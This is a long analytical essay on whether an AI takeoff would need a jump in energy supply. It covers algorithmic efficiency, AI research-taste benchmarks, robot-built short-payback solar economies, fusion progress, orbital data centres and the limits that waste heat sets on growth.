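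The comparison with Atari is less convincing because algorithmic efficiency has kept rising by about threefold a year, or 27-fold in three years. That doesn't contradict Cannell, who was arguing against a sudden jump of many orders of magnitude. But a takeoff would need only three of Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude to reach the thousandfold gain in the table.

A mathematical result from 2026 shows both the promise of better algorithms and the catch. AI models spend most of their operations on multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and later mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication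 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

For n = 10,000, n³ is 10¹² and n^2.25 is 10⁹. If those were the actual numbers of steps, the same chips could do the multiplication a thousand times as fast on the same power.

But an exponent leaves out the constant factor. If the fast method takes c × n^2.25 steps, it beats the school method only when n^0.75 is larger than c. The two methods break even at n = 10,000 if c is 1,000, and at n = 100,000,000 if c is 1,000,000. A matrix of that second size has 10¹⁶ entries, far more than the matrices in today's AI models. The earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them in practice. If Cannell is right that chips spend most of their energy on moving data, a method with fewer multiplications may also save less energy than time.

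The same proof shows that the lowest exponent any method can have is exactly 9/4, so software has limits of its own.

### Ideas need experiments

A more practical objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 AI researchers on some of its chips and uses the rest for 100 experiments a week. Better software lets it run 10,000 researchers on the same chips as before. If each experiment still takes as much computing, the larger group has to share the same 100 experiments a week, and progress speeds up by much less than ten times. In Ord's equation, this would mean a lower λ.

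More efficient algorithms can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a test model takes a tenth of the computation to train, the laboratory can run 1,000 tests a week. This helps with ideas that researchers can try out on small models, but not with ideas whose benefits appear only in the largest model the laboratory can train, because training that model always takes all the chips.

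The researchers can also choose their experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI does this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the comparison.

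The main measure is the computing needed to reach a given score. If the expert reaches that score in 20 hours and the AI in 10, the AI's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. For the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

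This is the most direct evidence so far that AI can make up for scarce computing power in research. Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into an existing forecasting model, assuming that it also holds for work at the leading companies and that the trend continues. The model's probability that better research judgement alone would set off a singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent.

There are reasons to expect less. The final scores, regardless of how much computing each AI used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The two findings are compatible because scores usually level off towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score in half the time without ending up far ahead. The problems were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike the hardest research. The 40 hours cover only the experiments, not the computing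 that the AI used to think, so the multiplier doesn't measure energy saved.

Reports from inside the AI companies are harder to interpret. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

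Then, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains. He meant AI that helps build its successors. The News International reported his comments in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The October report deserves more weight because it came with measurements, but both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a large share of the work and only keeping progress at its old pace. The need for human help also limits any speed-up. If people have to do a quarter of the work at their usual speed, the whole process would be only four times as fast even if AI did the rest instantly.

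DeepMind was adding computing power, so we can't tell from its experience what would happen if computing power stayed fixed. A proper test would be to hold a laboratory's chips and electricity constant for a year or two and see whether its software improved faster and faster, but competing companies have little reason to try this.

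## An economy of robots and solar panels that reproduces itself

Better software can make AI more capable on the same power supply, but software alone can't smelt steel or pour concrete. For a takeoff to change the physical world, something has to do the physical work and multiply much faster than people do. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that robots will do both. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Once such an AI can control machines as skillfully as people use their hands, robots and factories can build more robots and factories. The energy supply would grow with them, and on his figures it could eventually double in weeks.

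### Three stages

The usual account of an industrial explosion has three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. With expert guidance, the average manual worker might become about twice as productive, and firms might be run about three times as well. Twice as many people might do physical work, because AI would have taken over office jobs. Together these gains would raise physical output roughly tenfold. They would then run out, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

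In the second stage robots replace the workers, so the size of the workforce no longer limits production. The system of mines, factories and machines reproduces as a whole, without any single robot having to copy itself. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a more cautious figure of just under six months. But robots also need factories, and rough estimates suggest the whole system would take about a year to double the first time. Later doublings would be faster as manufacturers gained experience.

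The third stage consists of very small machines, which would be faster to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses living things as a guide to the possible speed. Duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours, and one species of bacterium doubles in under ten minutes. But duckweed can't make a turbine, and nobody has built a tiny machine that could. The second stage is much easier to analyse because it mostly needs familiar industrial processes.

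An industrial explosion would probably start later than an intelligence explosion and run more slowly, because copying a program is quick, while building a robot requires mining and refining metal.

### Energy payback time as a speed limit

An energy system's payback time is the time it needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

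Payback time limits how fast an economy can grow. Let P be the economy's power supply and T the payback time. Each new watt of supply takes as much energy to build as one watt delivers in the time T. An economy that spent all its energy on building more supply would therefore add P/T watts per unit of time:

dP/dt ≤ P/T, so the growth rate g ≤ 1/T

The doubling time is at least T × ln 2, or 0.69 times the payback time. For the panel in the example, that is 6.9 days. Real growth would be slower, because some energy has to go to other uses and panels wear out. (This is Lemoine's equation for a solar economy, with all the energy going into panels and none of the panels failing.)

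A solar panel that lasts 25 years and takes one year to generate the energy used to make it has an energy return on investment of 25. A panel that lasts one year and takes ten days to generate that energy has a return of about 36. The returns are similar, but a supply built from the second kind of panel could grow 36 times as fast.

Other industries also need time to replace the materials and equipment used to build them. A steel mill has to run for a while to produce as much steel as it contains, and factories use machine tools to make machine tools. The industry that takes longest to reproduce itself limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

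### What free energy would change

To find out which industries are slowest, Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots and computers replace every worker, then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. With American production methods, output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output.

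The rates in the next table come from a more streamlined version of his model. It assumes that factories run nearly all the time and that there are no offices or payroll departments, and it leaves out construction delays. A growth rate of 1.15 means that output multiplies by e^1.15, or about 3.2, in a year.

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix of sources | 1.15 | 7 months |
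| All electric, from solar farms of today's kind | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Free energy | about 1.5 | 5.5 months |

The last row assumes unlimited free energy, the largest possible jump in supply, so it comes closest to directly testing the energy-jump claim. The doubling time would fall by only about seven weeks, because the production of machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. Energy is the tightest bottleneck in this economy, but only slightly tighter than the next ones.

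Energy matters much more in the all-electric economy, where free energy would roughly triple the growth rate. Today's solar power has a payback time of 1.6 years in the model, compared with 29 days for machine tools and 19 days for steel. A fast-growing economy would probably have to electrify eventually, because cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and burning enough coal and gas to replace it would severely damage the climate. So it matters whether someone could build a solar supply with a much shorter payback time.

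### Solar panels that last a year

Ordinary silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and most of their mass helps them survive decades outdoors. That durability is nearly useless in an economy that doubles every few weeks, because year-old panels would make up a tiny fraction of the total supply. Binder therefore designed a complete solar power system in which every part lasts only one year and contains as little material as possible.

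The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light so strongly that half a micrometre is enough. A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it would generate as much energy as it took to make in about 28 hours.

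A usable supply also needs wires and batteries. This is the energy cost of a system that stores power for the night and sends it 1,000 kilometres:

| Part | Megajoules per watt delivered | Payback time, days |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, including extra ones to cover losses | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Whole system | 0.90 | 10.4 |

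The wires and pylons take nearly four times as much energy to make as the panels do. Without long-distance transmission, the payback time falls to 4.3 days, and with 3,000 kilometres of transmission it rises to 28 days. An economy trying to grow quickly would therefore put its factories next to its solar fields.

The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron, and release it by letting the iron rust. They lose about 45 percent of the energy put into them. Lithium batteries lose far less, but they need about ten times as much material for the same storage, and iron ore costs almost nothing to obtain.

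These figures assume today's methods of making aluminium, plastic and steel. If every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, the payback time would be 3.4 days. Much of that improvement is probably unachievable, because the best metal plants already use close to the minimum and have barely improved in decades.

### Factories and delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow supply to double every week. Two corrections make it slower.

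The first is for delay. Suppose a smelter uses a unit of energy some days before the finished panel produces any power. In a growing economy, that unit could have gone into something that paid off sooner, and the returns would have grown in the meantime. Energy committed τ days ahead therefore counts for e^(gτ) times as much, and the growth rate has to satisfy

g × T × e^(gτ) = 1

If robots worked without pause and the factories stood side by side, the average delay would be 2.4 days, and doubling would take nine days instead of seven. Copper refining takes a week but adds little to the average, because so little of the system's energy goes into copper.

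The second correction is for the factories. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62, so the cell needs about 16 days to process as much energy as went into it. In an ordinary economy it would run for years, and the energy used to build it would hardly count. But when an economy grows at a rate g, the average age of its equipment is only 1/g. The faster it grows, the less use it has had from each factory so far. If all the processes are added together, the payback time in days becomes

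T = 10.4 + 154 × g

where g is the growth rate per day. Since g can be at most 1/T, the solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day and a payback time of 18.7 days. The factories add about eight days.

| What the calculation includes | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time, days |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to make the solar system | 35 | 7 |
| The same, with processing delays | 29 | 9 |
| The solar system and its factories, without delays | 20 | 13 |
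| The solar system and its factories, with delays | 16 | 16 |
| The solar system, with factories as costly as today's, without delays | 7.8 | 32 |

Transport also lengthens the doubling time, but even with up to twelve days lost at every link in the supply chain, it stays between about ten days and a month for the different versions of the design. So the result doesn't depend on any one of these numbers being right.

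The estimate depends much more on how quickly robots could build the factories. The calculation allows two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest furnaces. Tesla's factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest large industrial projects of recent times, took 168 days. If the economy had to commit all its energy a year before getting any power back, the delay formula gives a doubling time of about three months, even before counting the factories. That would still be extremely fast, but much slower than doubling every two weeks.

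The rest of the economy might not keep up either. A solar supply that doubled every two weeks would be almost as good as free energy, but in the input-output model, an economy with free energy and present-day production methods still takes about 5.5 months to double. For the whole economy to double in weeks, someone would also have to redesign the machine tools, vehicles, robots and chip plants. Their supply chains are longer and more complicated than those for solar panels, and it's much harder to work out from physics how fast their production could grow.

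Even the fastest version of this economy involves no sudden jump in energy use. If world energy use doubled every 16 days, each day would add about 2.8 years of growth at the historical rate, so daily measurements would stay well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

### Materials, land and permission

Nobody has built this system, and some of its parts don't yet exist in the necessary form. Two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28 percent efficiency in laboratories, but no one makes them on a large scale. One of the battery's catalysts has to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the design and estimated how long each factory would take to build. The estimates look reasonable, but nobody has checked them against a working plant.

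The table compares the materials the system would need with world reserves, in millions of tonnes. Humanity now uses about 18 terawatts from all sources.

| Element | For 18 terawatts | For 1,000 terawatts | World reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Copper | 16 | 884 | 980 |
| Iron | 495 | 27,500 | 87,000 |

Caesium would run out first, at about 60 terawatts, which is less than two doublings of present energy use. Iodine would follow at about 70 terawatts. Neither shortage has to be final, because reserves include only what miners can extract at a profit today, and the sea contains a vast amount of iodine. Caesium is needed only for the perovskite, so a different recipe might avoid it.

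A more serious problem is how fast miners could supply these elements, which a comparison with reserves can't show. Mines produce roughly 35,000 tonnes of iodine a year, so the first 18 terawatts would require more than forty years of current output, along with about eight months of the world's copper output. The mines would have to expand enormously before the solar fields could, and the two-week doubling time applies to an economy whose mines have already expanded.

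*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that 3,600 terawatts of solar power would require 20 billion tonnes of copper. That is more than three times as much copper as geologists expect to exist in usable deposits, including undiscovered ones, and about six times as much per watt as in the minimal design. The paper still concludes that material shortages are unlikely to be very limiting. That seems right for copper, since aluminium can replace it in most wiring and makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust.

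Land is another obstacle. At 40 watts per square metre, generating 18 terawatts would take 450,000 square kilometres, about the area of Sweden, not counting storage losses. To add that much in 16 days, robots would have to cover an area nearly the size of Belgium every day. There is enough desert for the first few doublings, but somebody owns or governs nearly all of it.

Permits are slow to get today. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, a high-voltage line in the United States routinely takes seven to ten years or more, while the solar calculation allows a day and a half to put up an overhead line. Robots could do much of the physical work faster, but they wouldn't make landowners and courts agree any sooner.

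Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion without stopping it. He argues that if one country forbids the robots, another will allow them and grow far richer, and the temptation will never go away. This is a good argument that some country would eventually allow the robots, but it doesn't show that any country would let its solar fields double every two weeks. A country that did might alarm its neighbours enough to start a war. Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, interviewed Binder about the calculations, and a reader who reposted the interview thought the calculations showed that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because they give an upper limit on speed rather than a forecast.

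### Inputs that can't be multiplied

Economists raise a more general version of the objection about scarce materials. If robots can replace workers, an economy can multiply both its labour and its machines, but some inputs may not grow with them. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether such inputs would prevent "explosive growth", which they define as world output growing by at least 30 percent a year. They think land, energy and physical capital are the most likely to prevent it.

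They also estimate how far energy and land use could grow. By their figures, about 44,000 terawatts of solar power reach the Earth and people use about 40, so energy use could grow about a thousandfold. Their figure for current use is about twice the usual one, which makes the estimate more cautious. Cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand almost a hundredfold. If output needed energy and land in fixed proportion, it could still grow nearly a hundredfold, which would take about 17 and a half years at 30 percent a year. These limits are too distant to prevent a period of explosive growth.

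This argument shows how far the economy could grow, but not how fast. A thousandfold increase in solar power could still take a century of slow construction. The payback calculation addresses the speed, at least for energy. The total supply of sunlight is fixed, but people can multiply the equipment that captures it until they run out of places to put it.

For physical capital, Erdil and Besiroglu use China as a precedent. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its fastest, so they argue that explosive growth of 30 percent a year would be only twice the fastest rate already seen, and AI would help. The comparison is useful for growth at that rate, but economic history has no precedent for an economy that doubles in months.

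They also try to allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Economic growth has accelerated by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the age of farming, and one major new bottleneck appeared along the way, when population growth stopped rising with income. From this they estimate a roughly 40 percent chance that another would appear before growth accelerated by another order of magnitude. They then lower the estimate because the specific candidates look weak, and judge it "unlikely" that inputs of this kind will block explosive growth. A probability based on a single past event isn't very reliable, but it's a sensible reminder that the constraint that limits growth may be one nobody has identified.

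### Robots and chips

Computer chips are the strongest candidate for a bottleneck that limits growth before energy does. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States, estimates how much AI could speed up chip production over two to three years. It first assumes AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, then adds capable humanoid robots. Under these assumptions, estimated growth in the world's chip-making capacity rises only from 7 percent a year to between 8.4 and 9.1 percent, and growth for advanced chips rises from 14 percent to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent.

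The reasons are mostly physical. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine costs about $300 million and takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. A silicon wafer can spend months going through thousands of steps, and a fault in one step may appear only hundreds of steps later, so engineers have to run real wafers to find the cause. Robots would add little to the production line because it is already automated.

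The engineer admits that the estimate is "ultimately a guess". It also covers only about the time it takes to build one new plant, so we can't infer much from it about growth after the first wave of plants opens. But it points to a weakness in the input-output results. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate, because they are a small part of total output. This doesn't address the engineer's objection about time, since an economy could spend ten times as much on chip plants and still have to wait for them to be built.

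Existing chips could postpone the problem. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, and companies have added much more hardware since. That would be enough to run a large robot workforce for the first few doublings, if AI needs no more computation than a human brain and the hardware's owners can spare it from other uses. After that, chip production would have to grow as fast as everything else. At 18 percent a year, it would double in a little over four years, and the industrial explosion would slow to roughly that pace unless software kept reducing the computation each robot needs.

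A few tasks that only people can do would be less of an obstacle. Binder argues that if robots could do nineteen out of twenty tasks, the people who used to do them could all move to the remaining one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. In practice, many of those people would need training or wouldn't want the job, so the shortage would begin earlier.

### Automation first, energy second

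None of this requires a jump in energy supply first. At 0.9 megajoules per watt, building the first gigawatt of the minimal solar system would take about as much energy as the world's power stations generate in four minutes, or about seven minutes including the factories needed to keep it growing. If robots could then double the system every 16 days, it would match humanity's present energy use in seven and a half months. The world has long had enough energy to start, but it lacks machines that can do the work without people.

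Binder's simulation of the transition has the same order of events. He assumes that AGI arrives today and that people use existing production methods. Investors rush to buy machinery, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Output of machines and metals doubles within months, because today's economy makes far less of them than rapid growth requires. Electricity is the slowest of the main industries to expand, taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

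In this scenario, the takeoff causes the rapid growth in energy supply. Industry would still need that energy to keep expanding, because making a hundred times as much steel and aluminium would take roughly a hundred times the power. If a caesium shortage, opposition from landowners or a war stopped the solar fields from spreading, physical industry would soon stop growing too, although the AI that started the expansion could go on improving its software.

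## Fusion, solar power in orbit and the limit set by waste heat

Robots that build solar fields could make energy supply grow very fast, but without a sudden jump. People who hope for a jump usually look to nuclear fusion, and lately some have proposed moving data centres into orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. Neither yet supplies power on a commercial scale. Even with unlimited fuel, energy use on Earth could not keep growing forever, whatever the source, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat.

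### Energy gain in the fuel and in the plant

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into helium at about 150 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Fusion releases three to six times as much energy as fission, according to the physicist Tammy Ma in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

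Physicists measure progress in fusion by Q, the fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the plasma. The European reactor JET set the record for a machine that holds its plasma with magnets, a Q of 0.67, in the 1990s, according to ITER's *FAQs*. ITER, an international reactor under construction in southern France, should reach a Q of 10 by producing 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

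Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a tiny capsule of fuel, has passed a Q of 1. In 2022 it got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and in April 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules from about the same amount of light. But the lasers draw around 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, so even the 2025 shot released less than 3 percent as much energy as it used.

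Q leaves out most of the electricity a plant uses. *ITER Power Values* (Krivit, 2018) reproduces figures from a Japanese fusion laboratory that put the efficiency of ITER's heating systems at about 40 percent. Delivering 50 megawatts to the plasma therefore takes 125 megawatts of electricity, and the magnets, refrigeration and other equipment bring the total to about 200 megawatts.

The table shows how much electricity a plant with ITER's needs would produce if it converted a third of its heat. That heat includes the 50 megawatts of power used to heat the plasma. ITER itself will not generate electricity.

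| Q | Fusion power, MW | Electricity generated, MW | Electricity used by the plant, MW | Left for the grid, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 33 | 200 | −167 |
| 10 | 500 | 183 | 200 | −17 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 517 | 200 | 317 |

A Q of 10 would be a major achievement in physics, but this plant would still have no electricity to sell. EUROfusion, a consortium of European laboratories, expects power stations to run at a Q of about 30.

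### Fusion in late 2026

ITER's builders installed the seventh of nine sections of the reactor vessel on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two should follow by mid-2027. Assembly has recently run ahead of schedule, but the project doesn't plan to reach full magnetic energy until 2036 or to begin using deuterium and tritium until 2039.

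Private companies hope to be much faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is finishing SPARC, a smaller reactor with stronger magnets. Shankland (2026) wrote in August, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that SPARC would start up in the "coming months" and that its design allows for a Q above 10. Shankland works for the company, and SPARC has not yet reached that Q. The company raised another $1 billion that summer (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026).

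Helion Energy, which Sam Altman backs, plans to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma instead of boiling water. It had aimed to have a 50-megawatt power station producing electricity by 2028. Helion now expects full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). The station would supply about a twentieth of what the largest AI data centre draws today.

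Investors have put $14.2 billion into the fusion industry since 2021, but nobody has shown that the technology works at commercial scale (Marshall, 2026, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*). About 70 percent of fusion companies expect commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks, 2026, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*). They have an interest in saying so, though they also know their machines best.

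Even if they are right, fusion would add power gradually. ITER expects future plants to produce between 1 and 1.7 gigawatts each, about as much as a fission reactor. World electricity generation has lately grown by about 110 gigawatts a year. A ten-year discontinuity would require eleven years of growth, or about 1,200 gigawatts, in a single year. Supplying that much would take at least 700 of the largest fusion plants. In the mid-1980s, the busiest years for fission, utilities connected just over thirty reactors a year.

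ITER's staff imagine hundreds or even thousands of fusion plants in the early decades of the twenty-second century. A thousand plants would generate less than half the electricity the world generates now.

Tritium also limits how fast fusion can spread. It is very rare in nature, and the stock made as a by-product in fission reactors is no more than about 20 kilograms. By ITER's figures, a fusion plant that delivers one gigawatt of electricity would burn more than 230 kilograms in a year at full power. The whole stock would last about a month, so each plant will have to make its own tritium by letting neutrons from the plasma strike lithium.

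Suppose a plant makes 5 percent more tritium than it burns, and a new plant needs 10 kilograms to start. The surplus is nearly 12 kilograms a year, so each plant could fuel the start of another after about ten months. Fusion power could then double every ten months at most, even if robots could build the plants overnight. (Helion plans to use a different fuel, helium-3, which is also scarce and which it would have to make.)

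### Data centres in orbit

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, and a satellite that follows the line between day and night can stay in the sun almost all the time. A very sunny place on the ground averages about 250 watts per square metre over day and night. The same panel therefore collects more than five times as much energy in orbit, and it needs hardly any batteries.

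Several companies want to use this sunlight for AI. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Google announced in late 2025 that it would test its AI chips on two prototype satellites by early 2027. Starcloud, a start-up, had already launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 AI chip.

The main engineering problem is heat. A data centre on the ground passes its heat to air or water, but in a vacuum it can only radiate it. A good radiator gives off about 90 percent of the theoretical maximum, σT⁴, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 57 °C, or 330 kelvin, each side of a flat panel radiates

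0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴ = 605 watts per square metre

Each square metre of panel radiates 1,210 watts from its two sides combined, so radiating one megawatt takes about 830 square metres, a little more than three tennis courts. Heat from the Earth would increase the area needed by perhaps a tenth. If the chips needed a cooler radiator, at 27 °C, the area would be about 1,210 square metres.

That area is large but not prohibitive. Solar panels with 25 percent efficiency would need about 2,900 square metres to supply the same megawatt, so the radiators would have less than half the area of the panels. However, the radiators would add to the weight that rockets have to launch.

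If the panels, radiators, chips and structure together weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 20,000 tonnes, several times the mass that all the world's rockets put into orbit in 2025. At $1,500 a kilogram, close to the lowest launch prices of the mid-2020s, launching it would cost $30 billion. A one-gigawatt site on the ground uses about $3.5 billion of electricity in five years. Launch prices would have to fall to about $175 a kilogram for the launches to cost no more than that electricity.

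Google's researchers reached a similar figure. They estimated that orbit could compete with the ground on energy costs at a launch price of about $200 a kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s. The engineer Andrew McCalip independently estimates that an orbital data centre would cost roughly three times as much as one on the ground, excluding the chips. His result, like the $30 billion above, depends heavily on the weight and the launch price.

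Power accounts for only 6 or 7 percent of the cost of an AI data centre, so free electricity would be a weak reason to put one in orbit. Avoiding grid-connection queues, permits and neighbours is a better reason.

Putting solar power in orbit would not make energy supply jump either. Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane on a flight meant to carry about 100 tonnes. If the solar equipment weighs 20 kilograms per kilowatt, each flight would deliver 5 megawatts of capacity, so adding 1,200 gigawatts in a year would take about 660 flights a day. That 5 megawatts would take nearly four months to produce as much energy as the flight's methane alone holds. If orbital solar power had to supply the energy for its own rocket fuel, it could therefore double no faster than about every eleven weeks, much slower than Binder's solar fields on the ground.

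### How much power the Earth could supply

About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, nearly 10,000 times the 18 terawatts that people use. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI and long-term growth, estimated on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium in 2020 how much of this people could capture. He divided the total by four to allow for clouds, air and the angle of the sun, which leaves about 43,000 terawatts. The best laboratory solar cells convert 39 to 47 percent of light, so covering the Earth with them, including the oceans, would supply roughly a thousand times the energy people use now.

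Shulman doesn't expect cheaper solar power to bring this about by itself. Energy was only a small part of the cost of making panels when he wrote. If energy is 20 percent of the cost, halving its price makes the next panels only 10 percent cheaper, and the saving on the panels after those is smaller still. He guesses that a tenfold fall in electricity prices would increase consumption at least severalfold, but he doesn't expect prices to fall far enough for demand to reach planet-covering levels quickly. Covering the planet would take either centuries of population growth or robots and AI that could do the work without people. The large supply of solar energy therefore leaves room for a takeoff to grow, but it wouldn't start one.

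### Waste heat

A data centre turns all its electricity into heat, and nearly every other machine eventually does the same. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more.

The Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the other 121,000 terawatts. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature. If people released an extra P terawatts, the average temperature of the ground, now about 288 kelvin, would rise by roughly

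ΔT = 288 × [(1 + P/121,000)^(1/4) − 1]

At 100 times present power, P is 1,800 terawatts and the temperature rise is about 1.1 °C. This leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, 1,800 terawatts is 3.5 watts per square metre, about nine-tenths of the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists' best estimate of the warming from that doubling is 3 °C, so with feedbacks included, the waste heat would cause nearly 3 °C of warming, on top of any from greenhouse gases.

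By the same calculation, people's present energy use warms the planet by only about 0.03 °C. At a thousand times present power, the warming would be about 10 °C even without feedbacks.

These figures apply to fusion, fission and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly divert heat that was arriving anyway, but they can also darken the ground. A bright desert might reflect 35 percent of sunlight and a panel 10 percent. Where sunlight averages 250 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel would then absorb about 62 watts more than the bare ground, while delivering 50 watts of electricity at 20 percent efficiency. Solar power there could add about as much heat as fusion. Panels over dark ocean would add much less, and people could offset some of the heat by making other surfaces more reflective.

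Data centres in orbit would avoid the waste-heat limit, because their heat would go straight into space. This may be the best reason to build them, but only for a civilisation that uses far more power than ours.

### The Kardashev scale and growth at 15 percent a year

The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, has three types of civilisation. In the usual modern version, a Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

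K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. At 18 terawatts, humanity scores about 0.73. Type I then corresponds to 10,000 terawatts, about 550 times present power. A civilisation that got there with fusion on the ground would heat the Earth by nearly 6 °C before feedbacks.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how soon steady growth would carry humanity up this scale. They assume that energy demand D grows exponentially at a rate r from 633 exajoules a year, or 20 terawatts. It reaches a fixed ceiling S after

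t = (1/r) × ln(S/D)

The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 8,650 times that starting figure, and the natural logarithm of 8,650 is 9.07. If demand grew 3 percent a year, it would reach the ceiling in 9.07/0.03, or 302 years. At 15 percent, it would take 60 years.

A finite stock of fuel R lasts for a time of (1/r) × ln(1 + rR/D). Nachtrieb and Smith use this formula to calculate when demand would exhaust the deuterium in the oceans. The table adds a row for 100 times present demand.

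| Limit | Years at 3 percent growth | Years at 15 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times present demand | 154 | 31 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 302 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth to 100 °C | 333 | 67 |
| Fusion exhausts the deuterium in the oceans | 681 | 147 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 1,020 | 204 |
| Growth would have to outrun light | 1,340 | 237 |

The last row follows from geometry. The number of stars available to a civilisation spreading through space grows with the cube of its radius, so increasing its power by 15 percent a year requires its radius to grow by 5 percent a year. At a radius of 20 light years, the frontier would have to advance one light year per year, which is the speed of light.

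The arithmetic is right, and it usefully shows that an enormous resource adds surprisingly little time under exponential growth. But Nachtrieb and Smith say that raising growth from 3 to 15 percent shrinks "multi-millennial" timelines to decades. At 3 percent, the limits on Earth are already only a few centuries away. The longer timelines come from Kardashev's original assumption of 1 percent growth.

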